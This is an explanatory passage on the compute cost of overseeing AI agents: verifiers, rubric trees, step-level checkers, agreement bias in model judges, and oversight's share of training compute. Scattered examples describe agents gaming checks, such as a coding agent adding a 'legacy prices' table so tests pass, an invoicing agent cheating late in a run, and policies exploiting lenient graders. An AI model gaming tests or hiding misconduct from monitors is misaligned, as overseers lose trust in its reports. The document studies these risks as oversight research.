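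### A small model trained for the purpose

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with 0.6 billion parameters to turn each step in the same logs into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning. A much smaller network then processes the whole sequence of embeddings, compares every step with every other, and gives each one an error score. The method picks the step with the highest score.

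This is close to the ideal arrangement for an overseer, since a model reads each piece of text once and the comparison of distant pieces happens on short lists of numbers. It found the right step in 29.6% of the short logs and 23.0% of the Magentic-One logs. When Zhu and colleagues reran the GPT-4o methods, the best results were 20.1% on the short logs, with the correct answer supplied, and 7.5% on the Magentic-One logs. (On the short logs the original study had reported 25.5% for the same method, which gives some idea of how much these numbers vary.)

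The cost was similar to that of a single reading:

| Method | Tokens read, short logs | Seconds, short logs | Tokens read, Magentic-One logs | Seconds, Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 3,335 | 2.92 | 17,026 | 3.92 |
| Binary search | 6,703 | 5.41 | 34,771 | 6.92 |
| Step by step | 15,674 | 26.18 | 79,818 | 35.49 |
| StepFinder | 3,289 | 0.61 | 19,257 | 3.56 |

The saving in time over the fastest GPT-4o method was 79% on the short logs, which is the figure in the abstract, but only 9% on the longer ones. The tokens are much cheaper, however, because a 0.6-billion-parameter model reads them and generates no text.

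The reported accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because Zhu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for the two sets of logs and took the headline figures from the configuration with the highest accuracy. A configuration chosen for balance across several measures scored 28.8% and 21.3%. The training data consisted of 4,168 failed runs, most of them written by a language model that also supplied the location of the error, and the table doesn't include the cost of producing them.

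The error score also includes a bonus for early steps, on the assumption that later anomalies usually result from earlier mistakes. This is reasonable for honest failures, but in the invoicing run the cheat comes at step 33 of 40, and a policy under training could learn to misbehave late in a run.

StepFinder may be most useful for narrowing down what a checker that uses more compute has to read. Its three highest-scoring steps included the faulty one in 60% of the short logs and 30% of the Magentic-One logs. But because it was trained only on failed runs, it always picks some step as faulty and can't identify a run that was fine.

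### What longer logs do to accuracy

Zhang and colleagues sorted the Magentic-One logs into five groups by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130 steps. All three methods got worse as the logs got longer. In the longest group, their accuracy at finding the exact step was close to zero, and the step-by-step method had declined the most.

Part of this decline would occur even if the judge understood long and short logs equally well, because a longer log has more steps to choose from. A random guess is right about once in 11 tries on an 11-step log and once in 110 on a 110-step log. Accuracy at naming the agent is better evidence of understanding, because Magentic-One has at most five agents however long the run is. That accuracy also declined, though less steeply, so GPT-4o does seem to have understood the longer logs less well. However, each group has only about 12 logs.

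These logs are also short by the standards of current agents. They average about 17,000 tokens, which is half the length of the invoicing run and a hundredth the length of a 1.7-million-token record. Extrapolating from them to runs of many hours would be mostly guesswork.

The length of a run should matter less for checking whether the agent completed its task than for checking whether it did anything wrong along the way. If the task was to change a setting or export a file, the answer often depends on the final state of the computer, and the verifier can ignore most of the earlier steps. In a check for misconduct, each additional step is another place the agent could hide it and another chance of a false alarm. Results on one kind of question are therefore weak evidence about the other, even when the runs have the same number of tokens.

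### A rubric as a decomposition tree

An overseer can split the check of whether a task got done into separate criteria instead of splitting the log into windows. The best-known example is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper has a rubric arranged as a tree. The top node is the whole replication, the nodes below it are major parts of the paper, and the leaves are requirements specific enough to mark as met or not met. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, or about 416 per paper.

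A judge model marks each leaf separately, using the paper, the requirement and the relevant files in the agent's submission. Ordinary code then computes each higher node's score as a weighted average. With o3-mini as the judge, marking one submission cost about $66, or 16 cents per leaf. The agent's run, 12 hours of work with o1, cost about $400, so checking cost about 17% as much as the work. Neither figure includes a training update, so 17% is not the cost ratio r.

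The judge agreed reasonably well with human markers, with an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 combines the share of the judge's positive marks that are right with the share of truly met requirements that it finds; 1 is perfect.)

The number of subcalls depends on the length of the rubric, so grading the same submission would take no more subcalls if the agent had taken twice as many steps to produce it. But someone has to write a rubric for each task. PaperBench developed its rubrics with the original papers' authors, which is feasible for 20 tasks but not for the hundreds of thousands in a large training run.

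### Cheap verifiers for short runs

Newer systems get a model to write the rubric. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, used this method at scale to produce training data for a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser. A team of agents built on Magentic-One attempted tasks on real websites, and three verifiers decided which attempts were good enough to train on:

- A text-only verifier judges whether the actions and the final response fit the task.
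- A rubric verifier writes a list of criteria with points for each, marks the run against it, and accepts the run if it earns at least 80% of the points.
- A multimodal verifier picks the most relevant screenshots and checks that they support the final response.

The process yielded 145,603 accepted trajectories with an average of 6.9 steps. Awadallah and colleagues estimated the costs from a separate set of 600 trajectories, which averaged about 19 steps:

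| Cost per trajectory | o4-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | $0.57 | $1.03 | $0.94 |
| All three verifiers | $0.02 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Verifying as a share of doing | 4% | 5% | 5% |

At five cents each, verifying 145,603 trajectories would cost about $7,300. The real cost could be lower because most of the accepted runs were shorter than those in the estimate, or higher because the verifiers also judged the attempts they rejected.

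Checking can therefore cost far less than the work, at least when an expensive team of agents does the work and the verifiers look at only some of the screenshots. But the verdicts were mediocre. They agreed with human judgements 83.3% of the time, accepting 16.7% of the failed runs and rejecting 18.4% of the successful ones. If 500 out of 1,000 runs had failed, the verifiers would accept about 84 failures and 408 successes, so one in six accepted runs would be bad. Awadallah and colleagues could tolerate these errors because they wanted a large set of mostly good examples. An overseer that provides rewards in reinforcement learning can tolerate fewer, because the policy will learn to produce whatever kind of failure the verifiers accept.

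### Verdicts that are too kind

Mistakes by model judges tend to favour the agent. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested models from more than 13 families as verifiers of web, desktop and robot tasks. The models approved of flawed behaviour far too often, which the paper calls agreement bias, and some detected as few as half of the failures. The models also wrote out reasoning to justify their wrong verdicts. The bias persisted across more than 28 versions of the instructions and got worse as the agent became more capable relative to the verifier.

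That last finding counts against any plan to have a cheap model supervise a powerful one. Taking a vote among repeated answers from one model doesn't fix the problem, because the answers share the same bias.

Splitting the check into just two steps did help. The verifier first gets only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what good behaviour would look like. It then reads the trajectory and judges it using that description. This improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and overall accuracy by up to 14. In Zhong and colleagues' method for mathematics, a model similarly lists a problem's constraints before it gets the solution.

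The extra call is short and uses nearly the same amount of compute however long the run is. Separating the standard from the evidence may therefore be a better use of compute than cutting the evidence into many pieces. But a single call must still read the whole trajectory, so this method can't help once the trajectory is too long to read accurately.

### A verifier that investigates

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, went much further and turned the verifier into an agent itself. It checks agents that operate phones and computers by clicking and typing. It works as follows:

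1. The verifier looks around the device, or through the recording of the run, to learn what files, applications and screens there are.
2. It writes a rubric of requirements that the finished task must satisfy.
3. It chooses checks for each requirement, such as reading a file, querying a database or enlarging part of a screenshot, and uses the results to decide what to look at next.
4. Fixed rules combine the findings. The agent's own claim to have finished doesn't count as evidence that it did.

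On recordings, the verifier writes three candidate rubrics and merges them with a fourth call. It then makes up to three passes. Each pass uses up to four tool calls to look for support and at least two per mandatory requirement, with a minimum of four, to look for refutations. A task with four mandatory requirements therefore takes about 36 tool calls over three passes, plus four calls for the rubric and one for an initial judgement. This matches the paper's description of "tens of tool calls and model calls per trajectory". As in PaperBench, the count depends mainly on the number of requirements and only indirectly on the length of the run.

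Sun and colleagues say that VeriCUA costs an order of magnitude more than a judge that makes a single call. Their token counts suggest that the gap is wider. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, VeriCUA used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per run. Three simpler judges used 33,000 to 35,000 in total, over four calls. VeriCUA used about ten times as many tokens as all three together, or about 40 times as many as their average call.

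VeriCUA was somewhat more accurate than the three simpler judges. With every method running on Gemini 3 Flash, it judged 87.2% of the OSReward runs correctly, while the simpler judges scored between 80.2% and 83.7%. On the 284 hardest runs, it scored 70.4%, compared with 65.7% for the best of the three.

But in another table in the same paper, a fourth judge, which comes with OSReward and makes one call, scored 87.0% on the full set with the same Gemini model and 57.0% on the hard runs, far behind VeriCUA. Switching that judge to Claude Opus 4.8 raised those scores to 89.7% and 69.7%. Opus 4.8 costs more per token, but probably not 40 times as much. On these recordings, then, paying for a better model to read the run once seems at least as good as using a cheaper one to investigate it.

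VeriCUA did much better when it could inspect the device after the run. The table compares it with a judge that makes one call and is given only the instruction and the final screenshot. A false positive is a failed run that the verifier accepts. VeriCUA may abstain, which counts as a rejection in these figures.

| Test environment | Accuracy, one call | Accuracy, VeriCUA | False positives, one call | False positives, VeriCUA |
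|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 78.4% | 90.5% | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| Desktop computer | 73.4% | 79.5% | 27.9% | 13.9% |
| Scientific software | 71.6% | 86.4% | 24.8% | 5.4% |

On one set of phone tasks, the method used 39,200 tokens and took 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds for a model that writes one checking program per task.

Most of the improvement on the phone came from better evidence. When Sun and colleagues restricted VeriCUA to the screen, its accuracy fell to 77.0%, slightly below that of the judge that made one call, and it declined to decide in more than half of the cases. Letting it read files and databases raised its accuracy to 90.5%. A screenshot can show edited text that the agent never saved, and splitting the check into parts can't detect this from the screenshot alone.

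VeriCUA would not catch the invoicing agent, because its instructions for recorded runs are to check the final state and ignore the route the agent took. It would look for the correct total, find 118.00, and approve. An overseer could add requirements about conduct, but checking them would mean searching the whole run for violations, and the number of calls would again depend on the run's length.

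### Checking only the steps that matter

Another way to save compute is to check some of an agent's steps and trust the rest. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) does this while a coding agent is still working. A small model with 4 billion parameters scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is high, the agent carries on. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores those too, and the agent takes the best one.

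The paper gives a general formula for the cost of a run with checks at a share c of its steps:

(1 − z) × { x·[1 + αc(m − 1)] + y·[1 + c(m − 1)] + c·(x + βy) } + G

Here x and y are the costs of the policy's input and output in an ordinary run, m is the number of candidate actions at a checked step, and α is the price of cached input as a fraction of the normal price. The verifier's output costs β times as much as the policy's. If better actions save steps, z is the fraction by which the run gets shorter. G is the cost of deciding which steps to check.

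Suppose input makes up 80% of the cost of an ordinary run and output 20%, so x = 0.8 and y = 0.2. Let m = 3, α = 0.2 and β = 2, and ignore z and G for now. A run with every step checked then costs 1.12 + 0.60 + 1.20 = 2.92 times as much as an ordinary run. With 5% of the steps checked, it costs 0.816 + 0.22 + 0.06 ≈ 1.10 times as much.

If an overseer only judges actions and doesn't ask for alternatives, the cost would be just the last part in the curly brackets, c·(x + βy). That is 1.2 times the cost of the run if it checks every step and 0.06 times if it checks one step in 20. The 1.2 figure again reflects the cost of prefix reading.

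In this example, checking every step would break even only if the checks led the agent to take 66% fewer steps. The largest reduction Zou and colleagues observed was 19%.

They tested the method on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. For the MiniMax-M2.7 model the results were:

| What gets checked | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Three complete runs, then choose the best | 75.9% | 3.50 |
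| Every step, by MiniMax-M2.7 itself | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Every step, by an untrained 4-billion-parameter model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| 3.4% of steps, by the trained small model | 77.2% | 1.09 |

So checking every step wasted money. Selective checking improved the result by only 1.7 percentage points, and the result without any checks varied by about 1.4 points between runs. The gain is more believable because it was also 1.7 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions the small model never saw in training.

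The placement of checks appears to matter more than their number. In a preliminary experiment with single runs, the agent solved 75.0% of the tasks at 1.39 times the cost when every fifth step was checked. It solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost when only the steps where it was finishing up were checked, which took a fifth as many checks. More checking can also do harm, because a poor verifier sometimes replaces a good action with a worse one. On 202 of the harder-to-predict tasks, one version of the small model solved 72.3% when it intervened at fewer than 1% of steps and 67.2% when it intervened at all of them.

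The low compute total depends on Zou and colleagues leaving out the small model, which makes G zero in their figures. That model still reads the agent's history and scores an action at every step, so the prefix is still read repeatedly, though by a smaller model. The "3.4% of steps" covers only the steps where the compute-intensive part runs. The omission may be negligible for a very large policy, but it would not be for a small one.

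The small model also serves a different purpose from an overseer. It learned from examples of good and bad progress on coding tasks, so it might give a high score to a table of "legacy prices" that makes the tests pass. An overseer that used this score to decide which steps to check would probably skip the step that added the table, even though that is the step it most needs to check.

### Investigation, ensembles and recursion

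Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in May 2026 that neither debate nor agentic monitors, which investigate a run with tools, had beaten simple ensembles. An ensemble runs several monitors on the same record and combines their scores. It is easy to build, its cost is predictable, and its monitors can all run at the same time.

The VeriCUA results support the opposite conclusion. In a comparison that limited each method's effort, one of the simpler judges evaluated every OSReward run ten times. This raised its accuracy from 82.2% to only 83.5% overall, and from 57.4% to 58.5% on the hard runs. VeriCUA with a reduced budget scored 86.4% overall and 68.7% on the hard runs.

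Two differences help reconcile these findings. Ten copies of one judge mostly repeat each other's mistakes, as one would expect from agreement bias, whereas monitors with different instructions or underlying models can catch what the others miss. VeriCUA also checks whether a task was completed, and there is often decisive evidence of that somewhere on the device. A monitor for suspicious behaviour has no specific target defined in advance, so it may gain less from being able to search.

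The strongest evidence for splitting comes from longer texts. *Recursive Language Models* reports that GPT-5 scored higher on a 131,000-token text when it could divide the text among subcalls, at about three times the cost. The gain was far larger on questions about pairs of entries. Like a search for misconduct, these tasks required the model to use almost every line, but they had definite answers, and nobody had written the text to mislead the reader.

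Splitting may have helped so much more with texts of 131,000 tokens because they are nearly eight times as long as the average Magentic-One log. The longest agent runs can't be read at once, so splitting can't be compared with a single reading. A record of 1.7 million tokens, for example, doesn't fit in GPT-5's context, so an overseer built on that model has to split it or leave most of it unread.

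## What share of training compute the checking would take

During training, an overseer has to judge many long records, since a run can include hundreds of thousands of episodes. Paul Christiano, who had proposed iterated distillation and amplification, discussed the overseer's role in a post called *Thoughts on reward engineering*. In the comments in 2019, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, asked why the approach wouldn't be uncompetitive, since Christiano's overseer would probably take more compute than the reward functions other developers use.

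Christiano answered that an overseer that uses ten times as much compute as the policy is acceptable only if it runs less than a tenth as often. The policy would then learn from a mixture of scored and unscored episodes, which is called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. He added that even a tenfold slowdown could be very small compared with what developers would lose by giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well it works.

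Dai asked whether semi-supervised reinforcement learning would keep up with ordinary reinforcement learning, and why Christiano needed reinforcement learning at all if the overseer could demonstrate good behaviour for the policy to imitate. He also objected that a policy trained on a simple reward might learn to predict that reward internally and search through many possible actions for the best one, but a policy whose overseer used ten times as much compute as it did would have to predict a much more complicated judge. Testing each action would take more work, so the policy could try fewer of them, and it would have less capacity left for finding good ones.

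This loss wouldn't appear in any compute budget, because the policy would perform worse while staying the same size and writing the same number of tokens. No one seems to have measured the effect. A similar loss during training is much easier to calculate, since compute used for checking can't be used to run more episodes.

Christiano was right that giving up reinforcement learning would be a large sacrifice, judging by the gains it has since brought in coding and mathematics. But his remark doesn't address competition. A developer whose training is ten times slower also has to compete with developers who use reinforcement learning with graders that need little compute.

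### From cost ratio to share

Let the policy's cost for one episode, including the training update, be 1. A full check costs r, and the overseer checks a fraction f of the episodes, so checking adds f·r per episode on average. The share of all compute that goes to checking is therefore

s = f·r / (1 + f·r)

To find how many episodes a given budget covers, multiply both sides by the denominator. This gives s + s·f·r = f·r, so s = f·r·(1 − s), and

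f = s / ((1 − s)·r)

At Christiano's limit, checking an episode takes 10 times as much compute as running it (r = 10), and one episode in ten is checked (f = 1/10). Then f·r is 1 and s is 1/2, so checking still takes half of all compute. With a fixed budget, the developer can run only half as many episodes as without an overseer. Checking every episode would take 91% of the compute and leave enough for one eleventh of the episodes the developer could run without an overseer.

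To limit checking to 5% of training compute, a developer could check about one episode in 190 (f = 0.05 / (0.95 × 10) ≈ 0.0053). A run of 100,000 episodes would then include about 530 checks, which may or may not be enough to keep the policy from learning dishonest behavior.

### Estimating the cost ratio

Christiano's factor of ten was only an example, but one can estimate r by counting arithmetic operations. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses the same 2N to estimate training compute. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, 2N to process it and 4N to compute how each parameter should change. The policy therefore needs about 8N operations per trajectory token, 2N to generate it and 6N to train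 on it.

If an overseer of the same size handles m tokens for every token of the trajectory, it needs 2N·m operations, so

r = 2m / 8 = m / 4

An overseer a tenth the size has a tenth of that compute ratio. The table applies this to the 50,000-token example, in which a tree with short verdicts processes 2.5 times as many tokens as the trajectory contains, a tree whose subcalls reason at length processes 8.8 times as many, and prefix reading processes about 25 times as many. The table's figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

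| Method | r, equal size | Share if every episode is checked | Share with an overseer a tenth the size | Episodes checked for 5%, equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, short verdicts | 0.63 | 38% | 6% | 1 in 12 |
| Tree, long reasoning | 2.2 | 69% | 18% | 1 in 42 |
| Prefix reading, 50 windows | 6.3 | 86% | 38% | 1 in 119 |

For the trees, these shares stay the same at any trajectory length, because the policy's compute also grows in proportion to length. With prefix reading, r grows as trajectories get longer. At 5,000 windows, r is about 625, and checking every episode takes 99.8% of all compute. Limiting checking to 5% of all compute would cover about one episode in 12,000. Caching helps with shorter trajectories. If processing repeated text takes a tenth as much compute, the share for 50 windows drops from 86% to 47%.

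Checking at Christiano's limit would also take a smaller share of compute if he meant ten times the compute of only running the policy. The limit would then be ten times 2N, or 20N, which makes r 2.5 when training compute includes the update. Checking a tenth of the episodes would then take 20% of the compute.

The small overseer would save compute, but the estimate doesn't account for its accuracy. In tests by Andrade and colleagues, verifiers became more lenient towards flawed behaviour as the agent became more capable relative to them. A developer who used long reasoning or repeated votes to compensate would lose much of that saving.

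### What the operation count leaves out

Writing a token usually takes more hardware time than reading one, although both need about 2N operations. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the policy has to write its tokens one after another, while a grader can process all the tokens of a finished response together. According to *SortedRL* (2026), memory transfer speed is the main limit on how fast a model can write, because the hardware must keep reloading the model's weights and the stored context.

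Suppose writing a token takes five times as long as reading one, and training on a token takes three times as long as reading it. The policy then needs 5 + 3 = 8 units of time for each token it writes. For each of those tokens, the tree with short verdicts reads 2.27 tokens and writes 0.25, which takes 3.5 units, so its share of the total falls from 38% to 31%. The tree with long reasoning reads the same amount but writes 6.6 tokens, which takes 35 units, so its share rises from 69% to 81%. Slow generation therefore reduces the share taken by an overseer that mostly reads and increases the share taken by one that reasons at length.

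The estimate is more complicated for agents because much of an agent's record is tool output that the policy read but did not write. If the policy wrote a twelfth of the record, as in LoLBench, the tree with short verdicts would take 45% of training compute.

Training on the same data repeatedly lowers checking's share of the compute. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that the time for policy updates depends partly on how often training reuses the same data. With four passes over each trajectory, the policy needs 2N + 24N = 26N operations per token, and the short-verdict tree's share drops to 16%.

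Checking takes a larger share of training compute when a developer discards episodes after checking them. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, each one has a weight of zero and adds nothing to the update, so the developer may drop them. The policy has used only 2N per token on an episode dropped at this point, but the overseer has already done all its checking. If training drops half of all episodes this way, the policy uses an average of 5N per token, the tree also uses 5N, and checking takes 50% of the total.

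Running the environment adds to training compute, which reduces checking's share of the total. Coding agents need machines to run programs and tests, and the policy's GPUs may have to wait for the results. An overseer that only reads the record adds none of this overhead, but one that investigates with its own tools, as VeriCUA does, adds some.

All these shares are for reinforcement learning alone. If reinforcement learning makes up a fraction g of a model's training compute before checking is added, checking takes g·f·r / (1 + g·f·r) of the total, including checking. If g is one half, the short-verdict tree's share falls from 38% to 24%.

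### Where the time goes when fixed rules set the reward

Parts of this estimate can be tested against published accounts of training runs. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of training time for two models trained with rule-based rewards. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the first stage of reinforcement learning took 0.99 hours of generation, 0.60 hours of policy training and 0.44 hours of computing log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to write each token. Much of the remaining time went on restarting the generation software and sending it the updated model.

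Computing the rewards took 0.003 hours over 150 steps, or about 0.1% of the total. A tree that took 38% would replace a computation that took almost no time.

Policy training should take three times as long as generation, based on the operation count. For this model it took only 0.6 times as long, so each operation took about five times as long in generation as in training. That is the factor in the example above, if reading is as efficient as training. For the other model, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, the factor was only 1.7.

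In the second stage, generation took 81% of the time per step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. Even if all the remaining time was spent on policy training, an operation took at least 12 times as long in generation as in training for the smaller model, and at least 19 times as long for the larger. With a factor of 12, the tree with short verdicts would take 26% and the tree with long reasoning would take 84%.

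These factors are high both because generation is slow and because the rest of the system has to wait for the longest responses. The larger model's responses averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports the same pattern in other runs. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, generation took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model, and with limits of 32,000 or more it took over 95%. In one step, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites shares from roughly 70% to over 90%.

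An overseer could use some of this idle time by checking the short trajectories while the policy is still generating the long ones, so its subcalls might delay training very little. But better scheduling can put the idle time to other uses. In *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that moves GPUs between generation, grading and policy training as demand changes. On 128 GPUs, its throughput was 1.5 to 2.05 times that of systems with fixed assignments. With such a system, every GPU-hour spent on checking could instead have gone to more episodes.

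### Runs that use a model as the grader

In current training, the closest thing to an overseer is a language model that grades responses to open-ended tasks. Zhao and colleagues say the developers of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and Kimi-K3 have used such graders. Running a grader is a full workload that competes with the other training stages for GPUs.

Several of the published runs described here split the grading by criterion, with the grader reading the whole response on each call. None of the runs split trajectories into windows and combined the verdicts in a tree. They can show roughly how much compute a model grader uses, but they don't test how that compute grows with trajectory length when the overseer checks in windows.

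Two papers report how they divided their hardware between training and judging. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) used two GPUs for the policy and one for a judge that considers one criterion at a time and answers with a single token. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) used seven machines for reinforcement learning and one for a judge that handles up to four criteria per call. These figures count reserved hardware, which may be idle much of the time.

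*SHE* (2025) trains a model to judge the relevance of shopping search results, using a grader that scores individual reasoning steps. It reports that training took about 1.5 times as much compute as standard methods. If the grader accounts for all of the increase, it used a third of the total.

In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) counted the operations for generation, updates and grading separately, using a policy with 3 billion parameters. With rule-based rewards, updates took about 72% of the operations in the best runs. With a 7-billion-parameter process reward model as the grader, updates took 44%, and generation and grading took the other 56%. Their formula divides that 56% in proportion to the sizes of the policy and the grader, so the grader took about 39% of all operations.

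The formula r = m/4 gives nearly the same result. A grader that reads each response once and is 7/3 the size of the policy has an r of 0.58, so it takes 37% of training compute. Wilhelm and Kao also estimated their figures from parameters and tokens, so the agreement shows only that the two calculations are consistent. If the same grader handled 2.5 times the text, as in the short-verdict tree, its share would be 62% by Wilhelm and Kao's accounting.

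Their results also bear on whether using compute for feedback leaves too little for learning. The best policy trained with the process reward model solved 71.4% of the test problems, compared with 70.8% for the best trained on final answers alone, a difference of about three problems out of 500. The grader's 39% share of compute therefore neither helped nor hurt much. They describe the budgets as matched, but the number of training steps in their schedules depends on the policy and not on the grader, so the runs with the larger grader may have used more compute.

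In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions and measured how long grading took. Gemma 4 26B, one of the graders they tested, took 0.51 seconds on an H100 GPU to grade a response to a medical question, which comes to about 14 GPU-hours for a run with 96,000 responses.

The training compute to compare this with is less clear. Their appendix lists about 24 GPU-hours for training the 8-billion-parameter policy, which would make grading 37% of the total. But they also report about 11,300 GPU-hours for policy training overall, or nearly 250 for each of the 46 completed runs in their results, which would make grading only 5%. The overall figure includes incomplete runs and GPU time that runs reserved but didn't use, so the true share is probably in between.

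| Run | Grader | What the share measures | Grader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, first stage | Fixed rules | Time | 0.1% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, up to three criteria per call | GPU-hours | 5% to 37% |
| *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* | Model, up to four criteria per call | Machines reserved | 13% |
| *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* | Model, one criterion per call | GPUs reserved | 33% |
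| *SHE* | Model that scores steps | Total training cost | About 33% |
| Wilhelm and Kao | 7-billion-parameter process reward model | Estimated operations | 39% |

The model graders' shares all fall between 5% and 39%, about the same range as the estimates for the short-verdict tree with a small or equal-sized overseer. This makes the estimates more plausible, but the match is partly a coincidence, because the graders differ greatly in size relative to the policy and the responses were short. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, 2,048 in Wilhelm and Kao's experiments and 5,000 in Plesner and colleagues' experiments.

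### Why elapsed time is misleading

Developers often report how much longer training took with a model grader, which can make grading look cheaper than it is. *RRC* (2026) reports nearly the same training time as an ordinary run, but its grading models run in parallel and during policy updates, on extra GPUs that still cost money.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report both kinds of time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions with about 7.5 criteria each, and judged every criterion separately. One run used an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes its verdicts. The other used a "probe", a small classifier that reads the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

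| Judge | Total judging time | Elapsed time for the run | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-billion-parameter probe | 2.33 hours | 8 h 52 min | 0.643 |
| 8-billion-parameter written verdicts | 24.98 hours | 11 h 12 min | 0.594 |

The judging time is the sum of calls that ran in parallel, so 25 hours of judging fit into an 11-hour run. By the operation count, the larger judge should have used about 3.8 times as much compute as the policy, and the probe 0.8 times as much. The full run with the larger judge would therefore need about 2.6 times as much compute as the run with the probe, but it took only 1.26 times as long. Some of that gap must come from the parallel calls and the policy's slow generation. Elapsed time alone can't show how much of it was a real saving in compute.

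The probe is promising for an overseer because it removes most of the judging time and didn't make the policy worse. Xie and colleagues trained it on GPT-4o's verdicts on only 500 responses, which cost about $2.43. But larger probes led to worse policies, with final scores of 0.588 for the 4-billion-parameter probe and 0.506 for the 8-billion-parameter one. This happened even though both agreed better with GPT-4o on a fixed set of responses. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly the same high score, which left little for the policy to learn from.

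Plesner and colleagues similarly found that Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed about equally well with their reference graders on hard medical questions. But training the 8-billion-parameter policy with Gemma raised its score from 0.16 to 0.34, while training it with Qwen3 8B lowered it to 0.08. To safely choose an overseer that uses little compute, a developer therefore has to train policies with the candidates, not just test them on old trajectories. The formulas for s and f don't include the compute for that training.

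### What splitting the grading adds

The experiments give some idea of how many tokens smaller questions take. Plesner and colleagues' reference grader, Claude Opus 4.6, used 21,321 tokens per response when it judged one criterion per call. That was about 2.7 times as many as when it judged up to three criteria per call and reasoned less. In the extra calls, the grader mostly reread the same text. A tree over windows avoids this rereading, as long as the checker asks only one question about each window.

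The choice of model affects the cost far more. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, grading 96,000 responses one criterion at a time would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $43 with Gemma 4 26B. Opus used only 3.9 times as many tokens, so most of the difference comes from the price per token. The researchers considered the reference graders too expensive to train with, so nobody knows how much better the policy would have become with them. Policies trained with Gemma improved on average 95% as much as those trained with the best grader used in training, but the researchers didn't test whether the policies had learned to exploit Gemma's grading.

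*RubricEM* (2026) comes closest to the long agent runs that an overseer would have to check. It trains research agents that plan, search, review their findings and write a report, and a judge scores these stages separately. Splitting each run into windows would take many more calls. Plesner and colleagues graded 960 responses per batch, and unstable services and the cost of grading already kept some of their runs from finishing. If each response were an agent run that needed 22 subcalls, like the invoicing run, a batch would need about 21,000. Even if the judge used little enough compute to keep the oversight share low, the developer would need a service that could answer that many calls without delaying the next update.

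## Checking only a sample of episodes: what it teaches and what it misses

If a full check takes ten times as much compute as the episode it covers, a 5% budget allows about 530 checks in a run of 100,000 episodes. An overseer can use the verdicts as rewards to train the policy, or to find out whether the policy ever does something seriously wrong. The policy can learn a lot from a few hundred checks, but they reveal very little about failures that happen once in ten thousand episodes.

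### Scoring a few episodes and training on all of them

In 2016, Christiano proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the overseer scores only some episodes but the aim is for the policy to do well on all of them. ALBA, a scheme for building aligned AI that he published the same year, depended on this method. In ALBA, a person working with several copies of the current model judges the next one, so each judgement takes far more compute than the behaviour it evaluates.

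He suggested several ways to get more out of the few expensive rewards. A second model can learn to predict them, the developer can request them where they would be most informative, and simple proxies (such as whether the tests pass) can serve as hints while the expensive reward remains the goal. A reader of his proposal worried that a few evaluations might not contain enough information to determine what the overseer wants.

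For simple tasks, the worry turned out to be exaggerated. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players that never saw the true score. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the reward that a second network, the reward model, predicts.
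2. A person watches two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model learns from all the comparisons so far. If it assigns total rewards A and B to two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability e^A / (e^A + e^B).

A clip whose total reward is 1 point higher should thus be preferred 73% of the time. With 700 human comparisons, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. Nobody had written a reward function for backflips, but a simulated robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. People labelled under 1% of the policy's interactions according to the paper, or about 0.1% according to the abstract in the conference proceedings.

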